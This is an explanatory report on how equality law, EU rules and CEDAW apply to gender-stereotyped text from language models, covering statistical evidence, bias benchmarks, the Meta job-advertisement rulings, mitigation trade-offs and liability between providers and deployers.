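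Refusal rates suit this claim better than approval rates because the complaint is about people left without help. But a ratio of refusal rates exaggerates small gaps, so a judge should also look at the difference between the rates, which is six percentage points. At the men's refusal rate, the council would have refused 60 women, 30 fewer than it did.

A six-point gap is smaller than the 8.5-point gap in *Seymour-Smith*, where the claimants established a considerable disparity only because the gap had lasted for years. One year of figures from one council is weaker evidence. However, the current EU test has no fixed threshold, so the claimant has a reasonable but not strong case that the disparity is large enough.

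The council may also argue that the gap is an accident. Statisticians test this by asking how large a gap chance would usually produce if sex made no difference. The council refused 150 of 1,000 people overall, or 15%. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of its typical random variation, is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0226, or about 2.3 percentage points.

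Dividing the six-point gap by this gives a z-score of about 2.7. If sex made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the council would have trouble attributing it to luck.

If a smaller council had 50 applicants of each sex and refused nine women and six men, both ratios would be the same, but the z-score would fall to about 0.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The ratio measures the size of the disadvantage and the z-score measures how easily chance could explain it, so a claimant needs strong figures for both.

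Even a z-score of 2.7 does not show that the summaries caused the refusals. The women who applied may have had milder needs on average, in which case accurate summaries would lead to more refusals. Or the managers may have refused women more often for years before the council bought the software. The claimant would want the refusal rates from before the purchase, and the rates for women and men with similar assessed needs. If the gap appeared in the year the software arrived and persisted among people with similar needs, the summaries would be the most likely cause.

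Her best evidence would come from repeating Rickman's test on the council's own records. The council could run the same 1,000 applications through the same software with the gender swapped. If the women's summaries became more serious when "Mrs" became "Mr", she could show that the software reacts to sex. This would also give her a direct discrimination claim, and the council could hardly justify direct discrimination. The council holds the records and the software, so she would probably need a court or an equality body to order the test, or a judge willing to draw conclusions from the council's refusal to run it.

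If she gets this far, the burden of proof shifts to the council, which must show that the gap has another cause or justify the practice. She does not have to prove that she is one of the 30 women the council would have helped at the men's rate. Nobody could tell which of the 90 they were, and in the Czech schools case the Grand Chamber found discrimination without examining the applicants' individual histories. Her compensation would be harder to work out, because on these figures the chance that she missed out on care because of the gap is about one in three.

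### Why a good benchmark score proves little

A council or its supplier might respond to the claim by citing the model's score on a bias benchmark, a standard set of questions that researchers use to compare models. The score would seldom help a judge, who needs to know how a particular practice affected real applicants. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* demonstrates this mismatch in four case studies.

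One study looked at race and CV summaries. The researchers generated 250 CVs for a social worker's job and made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address that suggested a White, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small models summarised the CVs, and the researchers graded the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much a text overlaps with a reference version. Every model scored about equally for all four groups, and Llama 2 scored highest overall, so a company could have chosen it and reported that it was fair. The researchers then had another model use the summaries to choose applicants for interview. It picked White applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants when it used Llama 2's summaries, while the gap between groups stayed under 2% with Gemma 2's.

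The hiring manager was software, so the 5% does not estimate what human recruiters would do. But the experiment shows how a test can miss the outcome that matters in law. ROUGE measures overlap in wording, and two summaries can match a reference equally well even if one makes the applicant sound more employable. The researchers got a better warning from measures suited to the task, such as the tone and length of the summaries and whether they mentioned reliability.

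The case study on women concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions, which the researchers put to four chatbots to see how often the answers about women were toxic. Llama 3 8B was the worst of the four across all the tests combined, but the best when only Mistral 7B's questions were used. A company that had picked Mistral to write its questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion in good faith, and one acting in bad faith could choose whichever test made its chatbot look best.

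The other two case studies concern conditions of use. Gemma 2 9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller version when each question was asked alone, but did worse when the question came in the middle of a longer conversation. Users can also adjust settings such as temperature after a company has finished testing, which can change how biased the output is. A benchmark result therefore applies to a particular model under particular conditions, and the output in a claimant's case may have come from a different model under different conditions.

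The experiments on care and salaries illustrate the same problem. Sorokovikova and colleagues first gave their models a multiple-choice knowledge test, telling them to answer as a woman, a man, a migrant and so on. Only five of 720 comparisons differed significantly, and two after a correction for the number of tests. The differences were pronounced when the researchers asked the models about money. In Rickman's study, Gemma wrote more negatively about men, as measured by standard software for analysing tone. A reviewer looking for hostile language about women would have passed Gemma, or even concluded that it was biased against men, although the negative sentences in a care record are often the ones that get a person help.

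Benchmarks are still useful for choosing between products and finding problems early. For a legal claim, the better evidence is the deployer's own decisions about women and men, the software version and settings it used at the time, and the results of rerunning real cases with the gender changed.

### The rulings on Meta's job advertisements

The closest rulings so far concern a system that chose who would see a text but did not write it. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook and recorded who saw them. Facebook showed the advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. Global Witness reported similar results in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa.

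The Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann joined a complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender based discrimination*, the question was whether Meta's Irish company, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender and age in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled that the company had indirectly discriminated by gender.

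Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers, explain the Institute's reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job advertisements to users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in providing it. Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also found that because the algorithm can promote stereotyping if nobody monitors it, Meta had a duty to investigate how far this was happening and to neutralise it. Meta had not shown that it did either. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reported that the Institute objected to the algorithm showing "typically female professions" mainly to women.

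France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar result on 10 October 2025. The complaint came from Global Witness and two French organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. According to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the watchdog found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination. It gave Meta three months to report how it would make the advertisements non-discriminatory.

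Meta rejected the French ruling in November, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a spokesperson said, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Neither the French watchdog nor the Dutch Institute can force Meta to comply in the way a court can. The Institute's opinions are not binding, and the watchdog framed its measures as recommendations. In the United States, Facebook had earlier agreed in a settlement to build a new system to address discrimination in how it delivered housing advertisements. MediaLaws contrasts this with Meta's later decision to end its internal diversity programme.

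The French finding seems odd, because treating people differently *because of* their gender is the usual definition of direct discrimination, yet the watchdog called it indirect. This may be because Meta's software applies the same procedure to every user and only the results differ. But if the software uses a person's recorded gender to predict what she will click on, the case looks much more like the letters for Anna and Adam, and Meta should not have been able to offer a justification. Complainants may have preferred to claim indirect discrimination because they could prove the results from outside the company but not the reason for them.

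For a claim about generated text, the most useful part of the Dutch ruling is its approach to evidence. Outsiders ran a test that showed a pattern across many outputs, and the company then had to explain the pattern. Nobody had to inspect the algorithm or find a woman who had missed a particular job. Born and colleagues' 80,000 requests could serve as the same kind of evidence in a complaint about salary advice, and the duty to monitor for stereotyping would suit a chatbot as well as an advertising system.

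The Meta rulings are harder to apply to text because the loss is less clear. A woman who never sees a job advertisement has lost the chance to apply, and the software alone caused that loss, whereas a woman who reads a low salary figure can still ask for more. An equality body could treat the worse advice itself as the disadvantage, as it might with a human adviser, but neither the Dutch nor the French body had to decide whether to do so. A claim about CV software that rejects applicants automatically would be much closer to the Meta cases, because the system's output is also the decision.

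## Can accuracy or usefulness justify a stereotyped output?

Accuracy will rarely justify a stereotyped output about a particular woman, because what is true of women on average may be false of her. Accuracy is a much better defence when the text describes a group, as when a chatbot answers that most nurses are women. Cost and usefulness are weak defences if the company could have got the same benefit from a less stereotyped text. Companies often could have done so, although the known remedies work unevenly and some make a system worse in other ways.

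These defences matter mainly in indirect discrimination claims, because an employer can almost never justify direct sex discrimination. The directive on goods and services is somewhat looser. Hacker and colleagues note that it lets a business serve only or mainly one sex for a good reason, as with women-only parking. But that exception concerns who gets a service, so it would not help a salary adviser that serves everybody and quotes lower figures to women.

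### Which aim counts

A company can usually name a legitimate aim for its product, such as quick reference letters or cheap translation, and few courts would dispute it. The company will find it harder to show that the disadvantage to women helps to achieve that aim. A council that buys software to summarise care records wants to save its managers' time, but leaving out more of the women's diagnoses than the men's saves no more time than treating both alike. Llama 3 summarised the London records with no measurable gap between women and men, so a council could hardly call Gemma's gap necessary.

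The council's position improves a little if the claimant challenges the use of the software as a whole, which she may have to do if she cannot isolate the pattern. The time saved on every case then counts as a benefit to weigh against the harm, but the council would still have to explain why it chose this model over one without the gap. In American employment law, even after an employer shows that a practice is job-related, the claimant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

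### "Most nurses are women"

The defence that a text only reflects the world is often factually wrong. Models' rankings of jobs by gender match people's perceptions slightly better than they match labour statistics, and low temperature settings exaggerate any majority. If 80% of nurses are women, for example, an output in which every nurse is a woman is inaccurate.

Suppose a machine translator has accurate figures showing that 60 of every 100 doctors in a country are men. It translates into English one sentence about each of 100 doctors, and none of the sentences reveals the doctor's sex. Its mistakes then depend on how it chooses the pronoun.

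| How the translator chooses | Women called "he" | Men called "she" | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| "He" at random, 60% of the time | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| A coin toss | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Asks the user, or writes "they" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 60 of every 100 doctors are men, always writing "he" is the most accurate way for a translator to guess a doctor's gender, and also the most stereotyped. This gives the company a real argument, since using "he" and "she" in their true proportions would produce more mistakes. But always writing "he" is right for only ten more doctors in a hundred than a coin toss would be, and all 40 mistakes concern women. The translator also does not have to guess. Since 2018, Google Translate has offered both a "she" and a "he" version of some short Turkish sentences, so a company could hardly argue that no alternative exists.

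Hacker and colleagues reject on principle the defence that balanced training data were hard to find and that the output mirrors an unequal distribution of power and wealth. They argue that discrimination law exists to stop people from using custom or the status quo to justify repeating old biases, and that a developer must at least make reasonable efforts to diversify the output. Article 5(a) of CEDAW supports their position because it requires states to change stereotyped patterns of conduct. The International Commission of Jurists calls this duty central to the Convention's transformative idea of equality.

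The principle would go too far if it covered factual information. A student who asks what share of nurses are women needs the real figure, because a chatbot that answered "half" would hide the inequality that states have promised to end.

### True averages in insurance

EU law has dealt most directly with accurate averages for women and men in insurance. Women live longer than men on average, and men cause more of the serious road accidents, so insurers charged women and men different prices. Directive 2004/113 banned such differences in new contracts from December 2007. Article 5(2) let member states keep them where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, and Belgium did so for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*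 (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption was invalid from 21 December 2012, even though it had always required accurate data.

The fullest argument about averages comes from Kokott (2010), the advocate general who advised the judges before they ruled in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*. She accepted that insurers have to assess risk by groups, since they can seldom predict what will happen to one customer. But she argued that they were using sex as a substitute for facts that are harder to record, because life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet, smoking, sport and social conditions. In her view, neither convenience nor the prospect of higher premiums for some customers could justify this. She compared it to a health insurer setting premiums by skin colour because the risk of skin cancer varies with it, which would be plainly wrong.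 She argued that direct sex discrimination was permissible only if there was certainly a relevant difference between women and men, and that statistics alone did not provide that certainty.

Her reasoning fits the experiment in which language models advised women to ask for an average of $5,820 less than men. The models use a woman's name and pronouns in place of facts they lack, such as how hard she is willing to bargain. Women's average pay is also a worse basis for a decision than a mortality table, because low offers and low requests are part of the reason women earn less, whereas insurers' prices do not make women live longer. Advice that relies on women's past pay therefore helps keep their average pay low.

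After the judgment, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) let insurers keep using sex in calculations about their customers as a whole, for example to set reserves, provided it did not change what an individual paid or received. The same distinction works well for text, since a chatbot can say that most nurses are women without assuming that a particular nurse is a woman.

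### Where the insurance comparison is weak

The Court of Justice ruled more narrowly than Kokott proposed. It reasoned that EU lawmakers had made unisex premiums the goal of the directive and had treated women and men as comparable for that purpose. An indefinite exemption therefore contradicted the goal. Lawmakers have adopted no such rule for generated text. The directive does not apply to the content of media and advertising, and the European Commission told insurers that they could still aim their advertising at one sex.

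EU law still allows some use of averages. The Commission noted that Directive 2006/54 permits different occupational pension benefits for women and men where actuarial data justify them, and it thought the judgment did not affect this.

The facts also differ. An insurer that knows a customer's sex and sets her premium by it causes her a financial loss, which resembles the salary advice and could resemble a worse reference letter. The translation system has no information about the doctor's sex. The comparison is even weaker for a story about an invented nurse, because she is not a real person who could lose money.

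### Cost and user choice

Kokott's objection to financial reasons concerned direct discrimination, but cost alone is also a poor justification for indirect discrimination, as the EU court held in a case about Dutch disability benefits. The relevant cost is that of the cheapest remedy that works, even if retraining the model would be expensive. For a translation tool, that remedy may be a button offering "she" and "he".

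Companies may also argue that users get what they want, because the system learned from their choices. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has considered two systems of this kind. Breeze, a dating app, suspected that its matching algorithm showed dark-skinned users' profiles less often and asked the Institute for advice. The algorithm had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity, but it favoured profiles that other users tended to like. Breeze assumed that its mostly light-skinned users often preferred people of their own ethnicity.

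*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the Institute's 2023 opinion. The Institute accepted that people are free to have such preferences when they choose a date, but still found that the algorithm discriminated indirectly and that Breeze had to prevent this. Breeze had not tried to justify the effect, so the Institute did not decide whether users' preferences could ever justify it.

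Meta's job advertisements raised the same problem two years later because the algorithm learned from users' clicks. According to MediaLaws, 90.9% of the advertisements for typically male jobs went to men, and 78.6% of those for typically female jobs went to women. The Institute did not accept learning from clicks as an excuse.

If a novelist explicitly asks for a female nurse, the company can fairly say that the user chose the character's gender. But if a woman asks for salary advice and the model suggests a lower figure because it learned from other people that women ask for less, she did not choose that figure.

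### What reduces stereotypes, and the side effects

Developers can change the training data, for example by adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped. This is expensive, and Hacker and colleagues consider it practically impossible to predict a model's output from its training data alone. Developers can also train a finished model further. In *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model to favour the less biased of two texts. Further training does not necessarily remove stereotypes, however. In OLMo 3, it raised the number of women in the model's stories but left the stereotypes about particular jobs in place.

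*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four less resource-intensive bias-mitigation methods on ten small open models. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one category of bias (gender, race, religion or profession).

| Method | How it works | Runs in which the model chose fewer stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Model editing | Changes a small part of the model's parameters | 72.5% |
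| Instructions | Tells the model, for example, that an engineer could be any gender | 45% |
| Activation patching | Removes the internal signal for the targeted trait from the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | Removes the same signal from one layer | 35% |

These results are weaker than they look, because a change that moved the score at random would lower it about half the time, and only editing did clearly better than that. Chand and colleagues had trained the editing method on sentences from the same benchmark, which may have helped.

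The side effects were substantial. For each opening sentence, the benchmark offers a stereotyped continuation, one that goes against the stereotype and one that makes no sense. The coherence score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the sensible continuations to the senseless one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is:

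coherence × (the smaller of the stereotype score and 100 minus the stereotype score) ÷ 50.

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72. If a correction lowers the stereotype score to 52 but also lowers coherence to 70, the combined score falls to 70 × 48 ÷ 50 = 67.2, so the model is less biased but worse overall. By this measure, only 20.6% of the experiments significantly improved the model on the kind of bias they targeted. The correction made the model significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on other kinds of bias.

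These models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones kept their coherence better. The benchmark also has critics, and only 242 of its examples concern gender. So the experiment does not show that a leading company would face the same trade-off. *Acmite* (October 2026) presents a method that intervenes only when a request is relevant to gender. The method reduced gender bias across six benchmarks and three model families, while general ability stayed competitive. *Acmite* also warns that a model can show little bias when it answers questions and still hold strong stereotyped associations.

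Instructions are easy to add to a prompt but unreliable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested two changes to the prompt, and neither was effective. Asking the user which gender is meant avoids the problem, because the result no longer depends on what the model associates with a job. There seem to be no published measurements of how often users answer or whether they find the question annoying.

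A company's plea of necessity is weak if it knew of an effective remedy with few drawbacks. The plea is stronger if the company tested several remedies and each made the system noticeably worse for a group such as religious minorities. The court should ask to see all the tests because, as Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated*, a developer can pick the measure that makes its system look fair.

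### When a correction goes too far

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Varying the people shown makes sense when a request leaves their identity open, but most German soldiers of the period were white. Accuracy is a good defence for a picture or text about a documented past, and a company that abandons accuracy in such cases risks ridicule.

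Overcorrection can also harm living men, for example if a hiring model favours women's CVs. An employer facing a man's claim might reply that the preference compensates for past discrimination against women. EU law calls this positive action, and the Court of Justice allows it only within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), it ruled against a Bremen law that gave equally qualified women automatic priority where they were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because an individual assessment could still favour the man. A preference hidden in a model is closer to the Bremen law because it applies automatically, without an individual assessment.

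Correcting a skew against women does not amount to preferring them. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that calling a fairness correction positive action wrongly assumes that the data, the model or the rule for using its predictions was neutral. The Dutch Institute reasoned similarly about Breeze, saying that raising dark-skinned users' chances enough to remove the discriminatory effect would give them a more equal position rather than a privileged one.

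This argument depends on being able to tell when the skew has gone. That is possible in a test with matched CVs, because each sex should get half of the choices when the names are swapped. A developer that moves a model from choosing women 40% of the time to 50% has removed a disadvantage to women, and one that goes on to 57% has put men at a disadvantage. Stories have no such obvious benchmark, so it is harder to tell when a correction has become a preference for one sex.

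CEDAW gives states more room, because under Article 4(1) temporary special measures to speed up equality in fact "shall not be considered discrimination". States must end these measures once women have equal opportunity and treatment, and must not let them lead to separate standards. A government could rely on Article 4 to have a public careers chatbot suggest engineering to girls more often than women's present share of engineering jobs would warrant. An unexplained preference in a hiring model does not qualify as a special measure, because nobody has set a goal for it or measured progress, so nobody would know when to end it. The large number of women in generated stories does not fit well either, since more female nurses and secretaries would hardly speed up equality. Article 4 also does not exempt a private employer in the EU from the limits on positive action.

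### Which outputs a court would accept

Of the three scenarios, a court would be least likely to accept the letters for Anna and Adam. Their CVs are identical apart from the name, so averages about women cannot make the weaker letter more accurate. If the discrimination is direct, the employer has almost no defence anyway. The employer could also easily have removed names and pronouns before giving the model the CV and restored them afterwards. Other clues to gender might remain, but the name would no longer affect the letter.

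The career break is the most defensible reason for a difference. The European Commission told insurers that they could use factors correlated with sex if these were "true risk factors in their own right", so an insurer could charge more for a powerful car even if men buy more of them. An employer might similarly show that a surgeon who has not operated for five years needs retraining. This would justify a letter that states the dates of her break and any recent training, but not weaker praise for her earlier work, which the break cannot have changed. The employer's case would also fail if the system marked down maternity leave but not other breaks.

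Whether a machine translator's use of the masculine can be justified depends largely on the language. In Spanish or French, where the masculine is the grammatical convention for an unknown doctor, a court would probably accept it, as Germany's highest civil court accepted it on bank forms. In English, the translator could use "they" or show two versions, so calling a real female doctor "he" would be hard to defend if she could show that it put her at a disadvantage. If another sentence in the document shows that the doctor is a woman, "he" is a mistake, and the company cannot defend it as accurate.

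## Who is answerable, and what must states do?

A woman who loses out because of a discriminatory text can usually hold the deployer answerable, meaning the employer, council or other organisation that used the system on her. The provider, the company that built the system, answers to her mainly when it serves her directly, as the maker of a public chatbot does. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so states must regulate deployers and providers and give women somewhere to complain. The European Union has passed rules that would make such complaints easier to prove, but it has postponed the most useful ones until December 2027. The United States government now opposes indirect discrimination claims altogether.

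### How a treaty reaches a company

A council is part of the state, so if its software leaves women with less care than men, CEDAW applies directly. Article 2(d) obliges states to refrain from discrimination and to make sure that public authorities do the same. The council would still be responsible if a private company wrote the software.

A claim about a private recruiter depends on the state's duty under Article 2(e) to act against discrimination by companies. In General recommendation No. 28, the CEDAW Committee described this as a duty of due diligence to prevent discrimination by private actors. It said states must regulate employment, education, health, banking and housing, and it extended the duty to what a country's companies do abroad. The International Commission of Jurists cited the passage on due diligence in its comments on the 2026 draft about stereotypes.

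Due diligence concerns a government's efforts, so one biased letter from a recruiter does not put the state in breach. The state would be in breach if it had no law against such bias, if women could not enforce the law, or if it knew of a serious pattern and did nothing. A government could hardly claim not to know of the problem if its own equality body had ruled against an algorithm, as the Dutch and French bodies did with Meta's.

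Lawyers call these duties positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, because they require the state to act as well as refrain from interfering. Nadia Eweida worked at the check-in desk of British Airways, a private company, which sent her home without pay in 2006 because she would not hide a small cross. She lost in the British courts. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights held by five votes to two that those courts had given too much weight to the airline's corporate image. The airline was not a party to the case, and the United Kingdom had to pay her 2,000 euros in damages.

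A Lithuanian case is closer to automated text. In 2014 two men posted a photograph of themselves kissing on Facebook and received hundreds of hateful comments, some calling for violence. Prosecutors refused to investigate. In *Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that this refusal was discriminatory, even though private users had written the comments. The case would help a woman if a chatbot's output had seriously degraded her and the authorities had dismissed her complaint out of prejudice, but it would help much less if the chatbot had written her a lukewarm reference letter.

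The UN's 2011 *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* apply to both states and companies. They set out a responsibility for companies to respect human rights, but they are not binding and no court enforces them.

### What General Recommendation No. 41 asks of governments

The CEDAW Committee made its most specific requests on AI in the March 2026 draft of the recommendation. In paragraph 60, it asked states to adopt and enforce a regulatory framework for AI that requires the "prevention, identification, mitigation and redress of gender bias and stereotypes". It also asked for codes of conduct, more women in the design of AI, and women's participation in monitoring how AI affects stereotypes. In paragraph 47, it asked states to oversee and regulate companies, including those working on AI, and to make them set up "effective self-regulatory mechanisms". Elsewhere in the draft, it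 asked for channels through which women can complain to companies, and for official bodies that promptly investigate complaints about stereotypes.

The draft gives much less detail on the points that would decide a case about a generated text. It asks states to publish results transparently, but in a passage about campaigns, AI boards and apps that promote equality, so it does not clearly oblige a company to disclose its bias tests. It never mentions human review of automated decisions. It mentions redress in a single word, without specifying who pays or who has to prove what. Self-regulation is also poorly suited to correcting bias that companies have had little reason to look for, unless an outsider can check the results.

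Ortego sees the adopted recommendation as a foundation for developing states' obligations further. That is probably the right way to read its requests on AI. The Committee may have filled some of these gaps when it adopted the text in October. If it did not, a government could comply with paragraph 60 by passing a broad law that does little to help a woman who suspects her CV got a low score because of her sex.

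### The EU rules in December 2026

EU discrimination law already applies to employers that use software, and the AI Act of 2024 does not replace it. The Act mostly adds requirements that produce evidence. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for filtering job applications, will have to check their data for bias likely to cause unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Deployers will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, assign someone to oversee the system, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

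These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a week before the deadline, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on discrimination at work and in services, including through software | Already in force |
| Chatbots must tell users that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
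| Generated text must carry a machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| High-risk duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and public services | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

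The delay may last longer than these dates suggest. A system on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model can keep selling others. An employer could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool in 2028 that has never been through the required bias checks. Frequent updates may limit this, since replacing the underlying language model arguably changes the design.

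White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that the postponement does not cover the transparency duties. These duties do little about stereotypes. For example, a woman who learns from a label that a machine wrote her salary advice still does not know what it would have advised a man.

Many systems that produce stereotyped text, such as story writers, translators and general salary advice, will never be high-risk because they fall outside the listed uses. Software that summarises care records is a borderline case. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, but a provider can claim an exemption if the system only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasons before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see them.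 But the exemption is based on the assumption that preparing the material is less risky than deciding, and a summary that leaves out a woman's diagnoses can influence the decision without the manager noticing. Human oversight has the same weakness, because an overseer who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing from it.

If a chatbot is part of a very large search engine or social network, the Digital Services Act also requires the company to assess its service's effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The Omnibus makes these assessments the starting point for supervising AI in such services. Because the Digital Services Act addresses systemic risks, it suits patterns in outputs better than a rule about single decisions does, but it leaves companies much discretion over which risks to emphasise.

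The Omnibus did ban one practice that mainly harms women. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system to make realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without consent. Lawmakers could define this practice much more narrowly than stereotyping, and they explained at length why the ban was a proportionate limit on freedom of expression.

### What equality bodies can now do

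Two EU directives of 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination. Directive 2024/1500 covers equality between women and men at work. Directive 2024/1499 covers equality between women and men in social security and in goods and services, as well as discrimination on other grounds such as race. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to write both into national law. Equality bodies must be independent, have enough resources, be able to investigate, and have at least some right to act in court. Each state decides whether their findings are binding. According to the directives' preambles, the bodies should also have the staff and technical means to assess automated systems.

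Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies access to the documents that companies keep under the Act. Under the Omnibus amendments, they request these documents through the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Equality bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The right to see documents is of little use for now, because companies do not have to create most of them until December 2027.

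The Omnibus also lets providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Data protection law does not class a person's sex as sensitive, so a company could already compare outputs for women and men. The change helps with narrower comparisons, for example between Roma women and other women. The regulation expressly states that this change creates no obligation to test.

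The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first international treaty on the subject. It requires states to make sure that AI systems respect equality, including gender equality, and to provide accessible remedies. But each state may choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies or deal with them by other means. The treaty has no court or individual complaints procedure. Experts have also drafted a recommendation on equality and AI for the Council of Europe, but Council of Europe recommendations do not bind governments.

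### Provider or deployer

EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established" there, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

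Equality law divides responsibility differently, generally holding answerable whoever treated the woman less favourably. An employer that rejects her after a bad ranking is answerable to her, even if it bought the software from another company. The software company never dealt with her. The provider of a public chatbot serves the user directly, so it is answerable if salary advice counts as a service under Directive 2004/113. Meta was in a similar position, and the Dutch and French bodies found against Meta, not the employers who had paid for the advertisements.

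Several organisations may have contributed to a single text. For example, a developer releases a model, a software firm builds a summariser on it and writes its instructions, and a council chooses the length of the summaries. Any of them could have caused the difference between women and men. The woman sees only the council's decision, and the council may know little more about the model than she does.

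The AI Act deals with part of this problem. If an employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot that its maker never intended for a high-risk purpose, the employer takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly ruled out such use. The Omnibus introduced fines for failing to cooperate. But these rules protect the woman only indirectly, because the duties are owed to regulators and between companies.

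Hacker and colleagues argue that providers and deployers should both be liable for discriminatory output. If the liability were joint, the woman could claim full compensation from either company, and the two would divide the cost between themselves. EU data protection law already works like this when several organisations are responsible for the same harm. The main advantage is that a claimant would not have to find out which company caused the bias before suing. Joint liability would also give providers a reason to test for bias, since most of the legal risk now falls on their customers.

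The objection is strongest for developers that give their models away. Google does not have a contract with every council that uses Gemma and cannot control the instructions they write. Making it pay for every discriminatory use could discourage free releases, or lead developers to ban public bodies from using their models. Joint liability is much easier to justify for a company that sells a product for hiring or care, because it chose that use and could have tested the product for it. A sensible rule would make that company and the deployer each fully liable to the woman affected, and make the model's developer liable only if it hid a known problem.

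Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his discrimination claim against Workday proceed because it may have acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but according to its preamble discrimination alone does not trigger liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

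### Following a complaint

If a private employer in an EU country uses a language system to rank CVs, and a woman with a good CV gets no interview, she has several places to complain.

| Where | Against whom | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| National equality body | The employer | Investigate and issue an opinion or, in some countries, a binding decision |
| National court | The employer | Award compensation and order it to stop |
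| Market surveillance authority | The employer or the provider | Require corrections, withdraw the system, impose fines |
| European Court of Human Rights | The state | Find a violation and award money |
| CEDAW Committee | The state | Recommend compensation and changes to the law |

The cheapest first step for an applicant is to go to the equality body, whose investigation may produce evidence she can use in court. A court can award compensation, which must be real and effective under Directive 2006/54. States may cap the amount if the employer proves that her only loss was its failure to consider her application. In Germany the cap is three months' salary for an applicant who would not have got the job anyway. That may not cover the cost of a lawsuit with technical experts, so equality bodies and associations are more likely than individual applicants to bring such cases.

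Under Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation, and any fine goes to public funds. If one company made both the model and the system, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the provider instead. It can demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that do not comply.

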